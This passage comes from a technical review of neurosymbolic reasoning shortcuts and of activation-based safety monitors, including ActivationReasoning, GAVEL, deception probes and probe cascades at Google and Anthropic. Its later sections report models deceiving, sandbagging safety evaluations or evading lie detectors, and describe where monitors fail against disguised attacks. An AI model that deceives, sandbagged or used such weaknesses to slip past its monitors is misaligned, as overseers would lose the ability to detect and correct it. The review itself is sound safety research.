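where M₁, M₂ and so on are the numbers of concept combinations that lead to each answer. The count covers only shortcuts that always confuse concepts in the same way.

The number of shortcuts grows quickly. Consider a car that recognises green lights, red lights and pedestrians, and may drive only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight combinations means "go" and seven mean "stop", so there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. In one of them, the car reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, but it still stops for every pedestrian and its decisions always obey the rule.

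The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the emergency rule lets it drive when there are people on the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be equally misleading, because it would apply only to what the network classifies as a pedestrian.

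Changing the design of the system does not remove these shortcuts, because DeepProbLog and the three alternatives all treat definite concept values in the same way. Marconato and colleagues cite many cases of shortcuts in standard benchmarks, including driving tasks, but consider it difficult to say how often they occur in real applications.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder failure, in which a network satisfies a constraint without learning anything useful. For example, a network that never detects a pedestrian always satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". The risk is greatest when training relies mainly on constraints and has few labels.

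### When answers are enough

Some tasks have no shortcuts, such as digit addition when the same network classifies each image separately and the training data include every pair of digits. Two images of the digit d have the total 2d. If the network classifies each as v, the total is correct only if 2v = 2d, so v = d. This argument doesn't work for XOR because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 give the same answer.

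The data matter as well as the rule. If the only training examples were 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could classify 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both totals right.

Even without shortcuts, concepts can be less accurate than answers. Marconato and colleagues cite a result by Wang and colleagues for tasks that pass this kind of test. With k images per example, as the answer error approaches zero,

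concept error ≤ constant × (answer error)^(1/k)

For two images, reducing the answer error from 1% to 0.01% lowers the limit on the concept error only by a factor of ten.

Checking a complicated set of rules by hand is much harder. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that swapping pairs of concept values and checking whether any answer changes is not enough to rule out shortcuts. Even if every swap changes an answer, the task can still allow a longer cycle, in which the network reports A as B, B as C and C as A. The paper also proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. This means a shortcut is easy to confirm once found, but no known efficient method can rule out all shortcuts in every task.

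### Remedies

The most direct way to prevent shortcuts is to label some of the concepts. If the same network classifies each bit in the XOR task, labelling only the 0s or only the 1s prevents it from swapping them. A network that sees both bits at once needs many more labels. Labelling the combination 00 leaves seven of the 15 shortcuts, and removing them all requires labels for all four combinations.

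A second task can reduce shortcuts without concept labels. If the network must also give the correct answer for c₁ AND c₂, it can no longer confuse 11 with 00, which rules out the flip. A network that processes both bits together can still confuse 01 with 10, which leaves three shortcuts. The best second task is therefore one whose answers distinguish the concepts that the network can confuse on the first task.

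Other remedies change how the network learns. Researchers have trained networks to reconstruct the input from the concepts, or to spread their predictions over more concept values. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that both methods work only in limited settings and fail on harder benchmarks. It proposes having the network compare each input with prototypes, which are representative examples. This greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if inputs with the same concept form clusters in the network's activations. Texts that share a concept such as "threat" may not form such clusters, because they can look very different from one another.

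If a shortcut cannot be removed, the system can at least report its uncertainty. In the XOR task, a network could give equal probability to the correct bits and the flipped ones. For an image of 01, it would report 01 and 10 with 50% each. Both give an XOR of 1, so the answer is still certain, while the user can see that the individual bits are not. This requires the network to give probabilities for whole combinations of bits. If it treated the bits as independent and gave each a 50% chance of being 1, the probability of the correct answer would also fall to 50%. Another option is to train several networks and look for concepts that they predict differently even though their answers match, because labels would be most useful for those concepts.

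Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that avoids substantial labelling costs. For safety rules, it would be unwise to save on labels for the most important concepts, because a network can behave correctly in training without having learned them.

### Why this is difficult with a language model

These methods need a fixed list of concepts, each with a fixed set of values, before training starts. Digits and traffic lights meet this requirement. A pretrained language model has no such list, and the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from it depend on dictionary size and random seed. Even 100 yes-or-no concepts would have about 10³⁰ combinations, so the rules would need a structure that makes the sum over these combinations manageable.

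They also need access to training, because the error has to pass through the rule and change the network's weights. People who use a language model through a company's interface lack this access. Those who have the weights can retrain the model, but this takes computing power and may affect its other abilities. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and apply rules to concepts found in the finished model's activations, as the ActivationReasoning method does. The rules then don't influence what the model learns, so someone has to verify separately that each concept matches its name.

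## Running logical rules over a language model's activations

In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) built a system that links each concept to features of a sparse autoencoder, turns the features' activity into true-or-false propositions, and applies logical rules to those propositions. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using an existing autoencoder for one late layer of each model.

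### From features to propositions

A concept in this system consists of a name, a read-out and a threshold. The read-out computes a score from the autoencoder's features and takes one of three forms:

- A single feature, whose strength is the score.
- A weighted set of features, whose score is a weighted average of their strengths. This suits a concept that the dictionary has split into several features, as happened to San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet.
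- A small decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about feature strengths. A tree for hate speech might first check a feature for slurs and then one for educational use. Trees can express exceptions, which a weighted average with only positive weights cannot.

This step needs labelled examples, unlike training the autoencoder. Each feature is scored by the difference between its mean activation on tokens with the concept and on tokens without it. The single-feature read-out uses the feature with the largest difference, and the weighted set uses the top few. The tree learns from the same labels. The threshold τ is the value with the best balanced accuracy on the labelled examples, although a user can also set it by hand.

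The second stage computes the evidence for each concept at two levels. If a(c, t) is the score of concept c at token t, then

token evidence = max(a(c, t) − τ, 0)

text evidence = max(average of a(c, t) over all tokens − τ, 0)

A concept counts as true wherever its evidence is above zero. For example, if τ is 2 and "bridge" scores 10 on one token of a 20-token sentence and 0 on the rest, its token evidence is 8 at that token. Its average score is 0.5, which is below τ, so its text evidence is zero. Token evidence therefore suits concepts that a single word expresses, while text evidence suits concepts such as sarcasm, which may be weak on every word but present throughout a passage.

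### Drawing conclusions

The third stage applies rules that the user has written, such as

Bridge AND San Francisco AND USA → Golden Gate Bridge

The program uses forward chaining. It starts with the detected propositions, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are true, and repeats this until nothing new follows. If a second rule states that the Golden Gate Bridge is a suspension bridge, the first round adds "Golden Gate Bridge", the second adds "suspension bridge", and the third adds nothing, so the program stops. The system can therefore recognise the bridge even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

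Plausible rules like this one can easily go wrong. A text about the Bay Bridge, another famous bridge in San Francisco, meets the same three conditions. So does a text about a San Franciscan who photographs the Brooklyn Bridge, because the propositions don't record which bridge is in which city. The logic is sound, but the propositions it uses already have the binding problem.

The system can then steer the model towards the conclusion. If d is the autoencoder's direction for the concluded concept, the activation h becomes

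h′ = h + α ‖h‖ d / ‖d‖

The added vector is α times as long as the activation. For true-or-false questions, the researchers picked the directions for "True" and "False" by hand.

### Results on reasoning problems

Helff and colleagues used three reasoning benchmarks. One of them, PrOntoQA, uses invented categories, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows. In one problem, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, every vumpus is a shumpus, every shumpus is an impus, every impus is a zumpus, and no zumpus is fast. The model has to judge the statement "Alex is not fast", which is true. Getting from "lempus" to "not fast" takes five steps, or hops.

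Rail2Country, a dataset created for this work, describes a train whose cars have the colours of a flag and asks which country the flag belongs to. One version states the colours, while the other replaces some of them with comparisons such as "painted like a tomato". ProverQA uses more natural language. In one example, the model is told that cats that are good trackers help their owners and that Snuggles is a good tracker. It then has to decide whether "Snuggles does not help her owner" is true, false or uncertain.

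The table shows the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers. "AR" stands for ActivationReasoning. "Sampled reasoning" means that an instruction-tuned version of the model reasoned step by step four times and the majority answer counted.

| Model | PrOntoQA: 1, 3, 5 hops | Rail2Country: stated, implied | ProverQA: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51, 51, 50 | 41, 30 | 44, 34, 37 |
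| Llama, sampled reasoning | 92, 83, 71 | 91, 84 | 75, 64, 43 |
| Llama with AR | 95, 96, 95 | 75, 63 | 93, 91, 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49, 48, 48 | 35, 26 | 39, 30, 26 |
| Gemma, sampled reasoning | 97, 77, 60 | 82, 82 | 81, 67, 50 |
| Gemma with AR | 94, 94, 94 | 94, 86 | 94, 91, 70 |
| GPT-4o | 97, 74, 66 | 83, 69 | 81, 65, 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 80, 76, 64 | 84, 60 | 66, 59, 44 |

The jump from 51% to 95% partly reflects a weak baseline. The plain Llama and Gemma models aren't trained to follow instructions and do no better than guessing on PrOntoQA, while the instruction-tuned Llama gets 71% at one hop without special prompting. Sampled reasoning beats ActivationReasoning with Llama on both versions of Rail2Country, but it used about 11 million tokens, compared with about 2,000 for ActivationReasoning. The other models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results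 don't show how the method compares with the reasoning models of late 2026.

### Why accuracy stays flat over more hops

ActivationReasoning is as accurate at five hops as at one, while the other models get worse. Helff and colleagues take this as evidence that their system reasons robustly, but the systems had different tasks. The ordinary models received the facts and rules of each problem as text, whereas ActivationReasoning received them already translated into logic. Its language model saw only the question, so it never had to find the relevant rules among two dozen sentences or chain them together.

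If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes five steps without a mistake only 77% of the time. A logic solver makes no mistakes, however many steps there are. The remaining errors come from detecting what the question is about and steering the model to the right answer, and neither becomes harder with more steps.

The researchers' own tests support this reading. They varied the settings of the Gemma system one at a time, starting from seven features per concept, two active features per token and a steering strength α of 0.4:

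| Setting | 1 hop | 3 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 93.6% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Five features per concept | 59.3% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| Three active features per token | 65.7% | 63.3% | 63.9% |
| α = 0.3 | 75.8% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| α = 0.6 | 34.4% | 33.8% | 34.6% |

Accuracy is flat in every row, including those where the system works badly. With α at 0.6, it is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the steered model often outputs something other than "True" or "False". Flat accuracy therefore reflects the solver and is weak evidence about the model. The table also conflicts with Helff and colleagues' description of the method as stable across a broad range of settings.

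The instruction-tuned models also received the rules in structured form, so that both sides had the same information. With these rules, they did no better than chance on PrOntoQA. However, they had to do the reasoning themselves, and none of the comparison systems had a solver. A more informative comparison would use the same solver without the activations. For PrOntoQA, a program that searched the question for "Alex", "not" and "fast" might do as well. For ProverQA, a language model could first translate the text into logic for the solver.

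Rail2Country requires more of the detectors because the system has to recognise the colours in the description. When the description stated the colours, ActivationReasoning detected all of them in both models, yet Llama named the right country only 74.7% of the time. The steering seems to be the weak point, since the model can fail to state a correct conclusion that the solver has reached. Llama identified none of the Austrian trains and only 5% of the Nigerian ones. Gemma identified every German train without the method but only 15% with it.

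The printed rules for this task are also incomplete. Two of them are "blue AND white AND red → France" and "red AND white AND blue → Netherlands", which have the same condition in ordinary logic because AND ignores order. The system distinguished the two countries well, so it must have used the positions of the colours in some way that is missing from the rules.

The implied colours, such as "like a tomato" for red, are the best evidence for reading activations instead of words, because looking for the word "red" would miss them. ActivationReasoning detected 93% of these comparisons with Llama and 91% with Gemma, while features chosen without the method's search detected none. The Gemma detectors recognised "like a banana" only 12% of the time, however. The test also involved only ten comparisons, and the researchers selected features and settings on a separate validation set. If that set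 contained the same ten, the result doesn't show that the detectors would recognise new ones.

On ProverQA, the steering strength for Gemma was 10, so by the paper's formula the added vector was ten times as long as the activation. At that strength, the solver largely determines the answer and the model mostly just outputs it, which may be what a user wants.

### Safety categories

The last test used BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labeled for 14 kinds of harm. Helff and colleagues built the concepts from 3,700 examples and tested them on 3,000 others, using only Llama. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%. The first two rows use one feature per category. The first row uses the most active feature, and the second uses the feature that best separates examples with the harm from those without it, with a fitted threshold.

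| Read-out | Average of 14 | Terrorism | Privacy | Hate | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active feature | 57.9% | 52.2% | 58.5% | 52.9% | 50.7% |
| Best single feature | 73.4% | 52.2% | 85.1% | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| Weighted set of five | 79.2% | 72.4% | 89.3% | 79.7% | 51.1% |
| Decision tree | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.8% | 70.7% | 62.0% |

(The paper also prints the gains over the first row, but some of them don't match its scores. For hate, it gives 23.7 points where the scores differ by 17.8.)

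Better read-outs clearly help, and more than half of the total improvement comes from choosing the single feature and its threshold more carefully. For terrorism, one feature was barely better than chance, while a tree that combined features reached 86%. For hate, the tree scored nine points below the weighted set. Even the tree did poorly on misinformation, and Helff and colleagues suggest that the dictionary has no features that match this category well.

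This test barely measures logical reasoning, because each rule has only one step, such as "terrorism → unsafe". All the gains in the table come from the detectors. The paper doesn't compare the detectors with a linear probe trained on the same examples. A decision tree fitted to labelled examples is itself a trained classifier, so without that comparison we can't tell whether the autoencoder's features made detection better or worse than using the activations directly.

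### How detection errors combine

Detectors that are good enough separately can still make a poor rule. Suppose a rule has three conditions joined by AND, and each detector recognises its concept 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the rule fires in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

or 86% of the cases in which it should. With ten conditions, this falls to 60%. Independence is a simplification. If the three detectors all miss the same texts, the rule still catches 95%, and if they never miss the same one, it catches 85%.

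OR has the opposite problem. Suppose each of the 14 harm detectors raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless texts. A rule that calls a text unsafe if any of them fires will then flag

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

or about half of all harmless texts, again assuming independent errors. Exceptions turn one kind of error into the other. For the rule "hate speech AND NOT quotation", a false alarm from the quotation detector lets hate speech through. If the first detector catches 95% of cases and the second wrongly reports a quotation in 5%, the rule catches only about 90%.

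AND has an advantage too, because false alarms rarely coincide. Three independent detectors that each fire wrongly on 5% of texts will all do so on about one text in 8,000. So a conjunction misses some more cases but gives far fewer false alarms. ActivationReasoning looks for the best threshold for each concept on its own, which may therefore not be the best one inside a rule. A conjunction can often use lower thresholds, while a long list joined by OR needs higher ones.

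### Rules over trained detectors

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, use conjunctions for this purpose. Their system also applies rules to a language model's activations, but it uses a trained classifier instead of a sparse autoencoder. It has 23 concepts, which they call cognitive elements, such as "threaten", "build trust", "taxation" and "payment tools". The rule for a scammer who impersonates the tax office is

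Threaten AND Taxation

and the one for phishing (tricking people into revealing information or clicking harmful links) is

Create content AND (Click OR Provide OR Personal information)

To train the detector for "threaten", the researchers collected short threatening sentences and asked the model to think about making threats while revising each one. They recorded the outputs of its attention modules as it wrote. Detectors trained on these activations worked better than detectors trained on activations from simply feeding the sentences to the model. One small network learned to recognise all 23 concepts from 300 examples of each.

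The main test used Mistral 7B and rules covering nine kinds of misuse. For each kind, it included 500 harmless conversations on closely related topics, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group for the rule on racism. For comparison, the researchers also trained a classifier to recognise each kind of misuse directly from the activations. *ActivationReasoning* does not include this type of comparison.

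| Method | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules over concepts | 0.96 | near 0% |
| One classifier per kind of misuse | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads the text | 0.93 | 3% |

The rules did much better than the direct classifier on phishing (0.97 against 0.82) but slightly worse on a type of database attack (0.94 against 0.97). This is some evidence that combining concepts helps separate misuse from harmless talk about the same subject. Part of the advantage may come from the rule writers knowing which nine scenarios the system would face. GPT-4.1 generated both the training sentences and the test conversations, which may have made the test easier than real use. The false alarm rate was 0.8% on conversations from one existing dataset and 8.8% on conversations from another, UltraChat. At 8.8%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would have 88,000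 false alarms a day.

Rozenfeld and colleagues point out that a user can see which concepts and words triggered a rule, and can change the rule without retraining the detector. The rules and training sentences are plain text, so organisations can share them and use them with different models. Detectors trained on the English sentences worked about as well in Spanish and Mandarin.

The rules are still coarse. In most of the experiments, a concept counted as present if it had appeared on any token since the start of the conversation, so a threat in a short story and a later question about income tax would together satisfy the rule for the tax scam. The rule for election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which as worded also covers a neutral guide for voters. Such mistakes are easier to find in a readable rule, but someone still has to check the rules for them.

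### Minimal sets of concepts behind a prediction

Logic over concepts can also help explain a decision that a network has already made. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sets of concepts on which an image classifier's answer depends. An abductive explanation is a set that is enough to keep the answer the same when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the answer. Both must be minimal, meaning that no concept in the set is superfluous.

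Suppose a network answers "deer" if an image contains a forest, or if it contains both antlers and fur, and one photograph shows all three. The abductive explanations are {forest} and {antlers, fur}, since either is enough for the answer. The contrastive explanations are {forest, antlers} and {forest, fur}, since erasing either pair makes both conditions fail. Erasing one concept at a time would not change the answer, which might suggest that none of the three matters. Every contrastive explanation must contain at least one concept from every abductive explanation, and one of the paper's search algorithms uses this link to find both kinds together.

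The researchers took their concept directions from CLIP's text encoder and used linear maps to apply them to two other image networks. They compared three ways to erase concepts, including a new one that changes an activation z to

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept directions, and t lists the target readings, which are 0 for erased concepts and the original values for the rest. G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of CᵀC and corrects for overlaps between directions. With one direction, the formula reduces to ordinary ablation. With several, it avoids removing part of "forest" along with "tree" when their directions overlap, as long as the target readings are compatible.

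Proving that {forest} is sufficient would require testing it with every combination of the other concepts, and 300 concepts have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the answer away from the original one, so a single test with all other concepts erased is enough. But the assumption often fails. When they restored up to ten random concepts, the answer stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the network and the type of image. The abductive sets are therefore only probably sufficient. Canizales and colleagues prove that the contrastive sets don't need the assumption.

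The search found hundreds or thousands of explanations for some groups of images, but a few short ones covered most cases. With the best erasure method, five or fewer explanations covered every image in each of the four groups that the paper examines most closely. Some explanations were sensible, such as {harbour} for a ship. Others, such as {fairy} for satellite images of farmland, suggested that a network relied on the wrong things or that a concept direction didn't match its name. The logic guarantees at most that a set of concepts has a certain effect, and doesn't show which of these two faults is present.

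### Searching for inputs that break a rule

Instead of explaining an answer, one can state how concepts ought to be related and search for an image on which the network breaks the rule. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose this as a new kind of adversarial attack. An ordinary attack makes tiny changes to a picture until the network's answer changes, for instance until it no longer recognises a stop sign. Their version attacks a rule such as

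red AND octagonal → stop sign

Small linear probes on the network's layers detect whether the sign is "red" and "octagonal". The attack succeeds only if both remain true while "stop sign" becomes false. An ordinary attack might succeed by making the network detect grey instead of red, in which case rejecting "stop sign" would be consistent with what the network detected. That wouldn't count here, because the rule doesn't cover grey signs.

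To give the search a gradient to follow, the method uses degrees of truth, as Logic Tensor Networks do. If AND multiplies the degrees, the extent of the violation is

red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign)

With readings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, this is 0.036. It rises to 0.65 if the attack keeps the first two readings and lowers the third to 0.1. Existing attack methods can maximise this number the same way they normally maximise the error in the answer.

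Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the set of outputs that break such a rule is never larger than the set that would satisfy an ordinary attack. They expect this to make the search more efficient and to produce better examples for retraining, but the paper contains no experiments, and outputs in a smaller set may be harder to find.

A successful attack can have two causes. The network may have misclassified a red octagon, or the changes may have made the probe for "red" fire on a sign that was no longer red. Retraining the network would address only the first. Both matter for a safety monitor because its rules depend on the detectors. Rozenfeld and colleagues mention that an attacker could similarly evade their own system by getting the model to run a scam without activating the concept "threaten". They expect this to be difficult because a scam without threats is much less effective, but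 they leave testing it to future work.

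## Detecting unsafe behaviour from concept representations

ActivationReasoning and GAVEL combine several concepts in a rule, but a safety monitor can also look for a single concept, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. It can be useful to look for the concept in the activations because the text may not reveal it. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour alone can fail against a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. Using a probe also adds almost no computation, since the model computes its activations anyway.

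### From an activation to an alarm

Designers of a monitor first need examples of the concept it should detect. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) created examples for deception from 306 true statements, following a method by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research. They put each statement into two conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, one with opening instructions that called the assistant honest and one with instructions that called it deceptive. In both, the user asked for a fact and the assistant replied with the true statement minus its last five words, so the reply could still end truthfully or not.

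Bajwa and Poesio trained the probe only on the tokens of the reply, which are identical in both conversations. The instructions contain the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a probe trained on them could simply detect that word. Any difference in the activations on the reply tokens comes from the instructions, although it might represent the mention of deception as well as an intention to deceive.

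Negative examples need as much care here as they did for medical images. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim, 29% of the negative examples were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A probe that had learned to detect only agreement would misclassify these. Bajwa and Poesio fitted a classifier and a difference of means. The classifier was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better at detecting sycophancy, so neither method is best for every concept.

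A probe scores each token, but an alarm needs one score for the whole text. Suppose a harmful request has ten tokens that score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and an alarm requires a score above 0. In a text of 20 tokens, the average is 2 and the alarm goes off. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.94 and the monitor misses the request. Taking the highest token score instead gives 5 in both texts, but a single stray token with a score of 8 would also set off the alarm. A compromise is to average every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average, which gives 5 for the request and only −0.1 for the stray token. Attention pooling instead learns how much weight to give each token.

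Researchers often compare probes by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Computing the AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but using a probe as a monitor does, and the AUROC does not show how many false alarms a given threshold will cause.

Finally, someone has to decide whether an alarm stops the answer, passes the conversation to a detector that uses more compute, or queues it for human review. Stopping an answer harms an innocent user more than a second check does, so it needs a higher threshold.

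### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In one test the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression was the best of several methods at separating deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception, but the methods performed about equally at separating deceptive responses from honest ones. The second comparison tests for deception more directly, because unrelated transcripts also differ in topic.

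Bajwa and Poesio based their conclusions on two datasets that differ from the training examples. One has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The question and answer are the same in both versions, and only the background information makes the answer a lie. The other has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive answers differ. Tests like these are necessary because a deception probe may rely on cues that accompany deception, as the image probes relied on backgrounds. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for true statements failed after simple changes to the statements, such as negation.

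Ready-made features can fail too. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that autoencoder features with "deception" in their automatic labels failed in clear cases of strategic lying. Either the labels were poor or the model's lying involved many features at once. In a separate insider-trading test, some patterns in the features did distinguish the model's responses.

In the constructed scenarios, the researchers know which answers are deceptive because the scenario determines it. They can't be sure when a model deceives on its own initiative, because a false statement may be a mistake and nobody can directly observe the model's intention. A high score on prompted lies is therefore only indirect evidence that a probe would detect unprompted ones. Naseem (2026) adds in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that lie detectors can become less reliable when a model is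 trained to evade them.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of bad conversations, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is bad. A million conversations then give these numbers:

| | Bad | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 |

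Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if p is the share of bad conversations, r the share of them that the monitor catches and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Catching every bad conversation would raise the share of flagged conversations that are actually bad to only 0.99%, while reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. The original monitor has a balanced accuracy of 97%, slightly above the 96% of GAVEL's rules, but GAVEL would be far more useful at this base rate because it had almost no false alarms in the same test.

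This is why designers use monitors in stages. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates checks only the 10,094 conversations that the first one flagged, and its errors are independent of the first's. About 90 bad and 100 harmless conversations remain, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. The second detector examines only 1% of the traffic, but it misses five bad conversations that the first one caught. In practice, the two detectors' errors will partly coincide, which reduces the gain.

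### Monitors in deployed systems

Google uses probes in publicly available versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the experiments behind them, which tested whether probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because such requests resemble legitimate questions from security staff and programmers.

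The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts but also tested them on long ones. The long harmless prompts contained whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks hid a harmful request in similar material. The table shows error rates for four ways of pooling and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as a detector that reads the text.

| Detector | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long prompts |
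|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest score | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest window average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging the probe's scores missed nearly every attack in long prompts, although the same probe caught 86% of attacks in short ones. Taking the highest score solved that problem but caused many more false alarms, since a stray high score is more likely among a million tokens. The window method, which combines ten-token windows with attention weights, avoided both problems. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

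To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. The window probe still raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 78 would be real. They therefore also tested a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies those in between. Passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. None of these detectors is robust to deliberately disguised attacks. When another model rewrote the attacks to look like stories, the window probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

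Anthropic developed a similar cascade to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a probe on the activations of all layers. They could run it on every token because such a probe needs little computation. In a comparison using small open models, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate detector with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

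The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a complete exchange. Two exchanges might begin identically and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and giving position t the weight

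w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

in the loss, where z_t is the averaged score at that position and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Positions with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the beginning as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which makes sense because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the purpose, examines the exchange. The final score combines the two:

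final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This system ran on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, which amounts to about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals per million queries. It used about one fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran a large classifier on everything. The flag rate does not show how many of the 500 refusals would have been justified, since that depends on how many users were asking for dangerous help.

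The probe's errors and the classifier's errors were more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers, which supports combining them. Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Human testing gives better evidence of robustness than a fixed test set would, but a rate based on one discovery is very uncertain.

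### Autoencoder features against simple probes

Both companies use trained probes. Helff and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features instead, but did not compare them with a simple probe. Other researchers have made that comparison on different tasks.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they trained classifiers on up to 128 autoencoder features, choosing those whose mean strength differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They then simulated a user who picks the best method for each task using validation data, with and without the autoencoder classifiers among the options.

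In a study by Kantamneni and colleagues, a user picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected readable features to help most under difficult conditions, because a probe that uses a few relevant features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But the features gave no improvement on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. An ordinary classifier did better than the autoencoder probe when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

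In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training), then tested them on other jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that looked harmful. A linear probe reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe that used about 20 autoencoder features fitted the training data but did worse on the new prompts. Training a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation also lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

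An AUROC of 0.999 is less impressive when harmful prompts are rare. Among a million prompts, 100 of them harmful, about 1,000 harmless prompts would on average score higher than a given harmful one. The comparison still clearly favours the probe. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the probe succeeds by combining many other concepts. A monitor can use such a combination, even though it gives little insight into the model.

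Autoencoders can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' experiment, one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only the harmless ones included questions. A linear probe would probably have learned this difference and scored misleadingly well. The team corrected the data before comparing the methods, so the winning probe had benefited from the autoencoder. Autoencoders are not the only way to find such faults, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest. Smith and colleagues gave further autoencoder research a lower priority but kept the method for investigating unexplained behaviour.

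### Describing activations in plain language

Autoencoder features still need names, and a dictionary may lack the concept that matters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary text. Their method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to compute the original activation. Training minimises the average of

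L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

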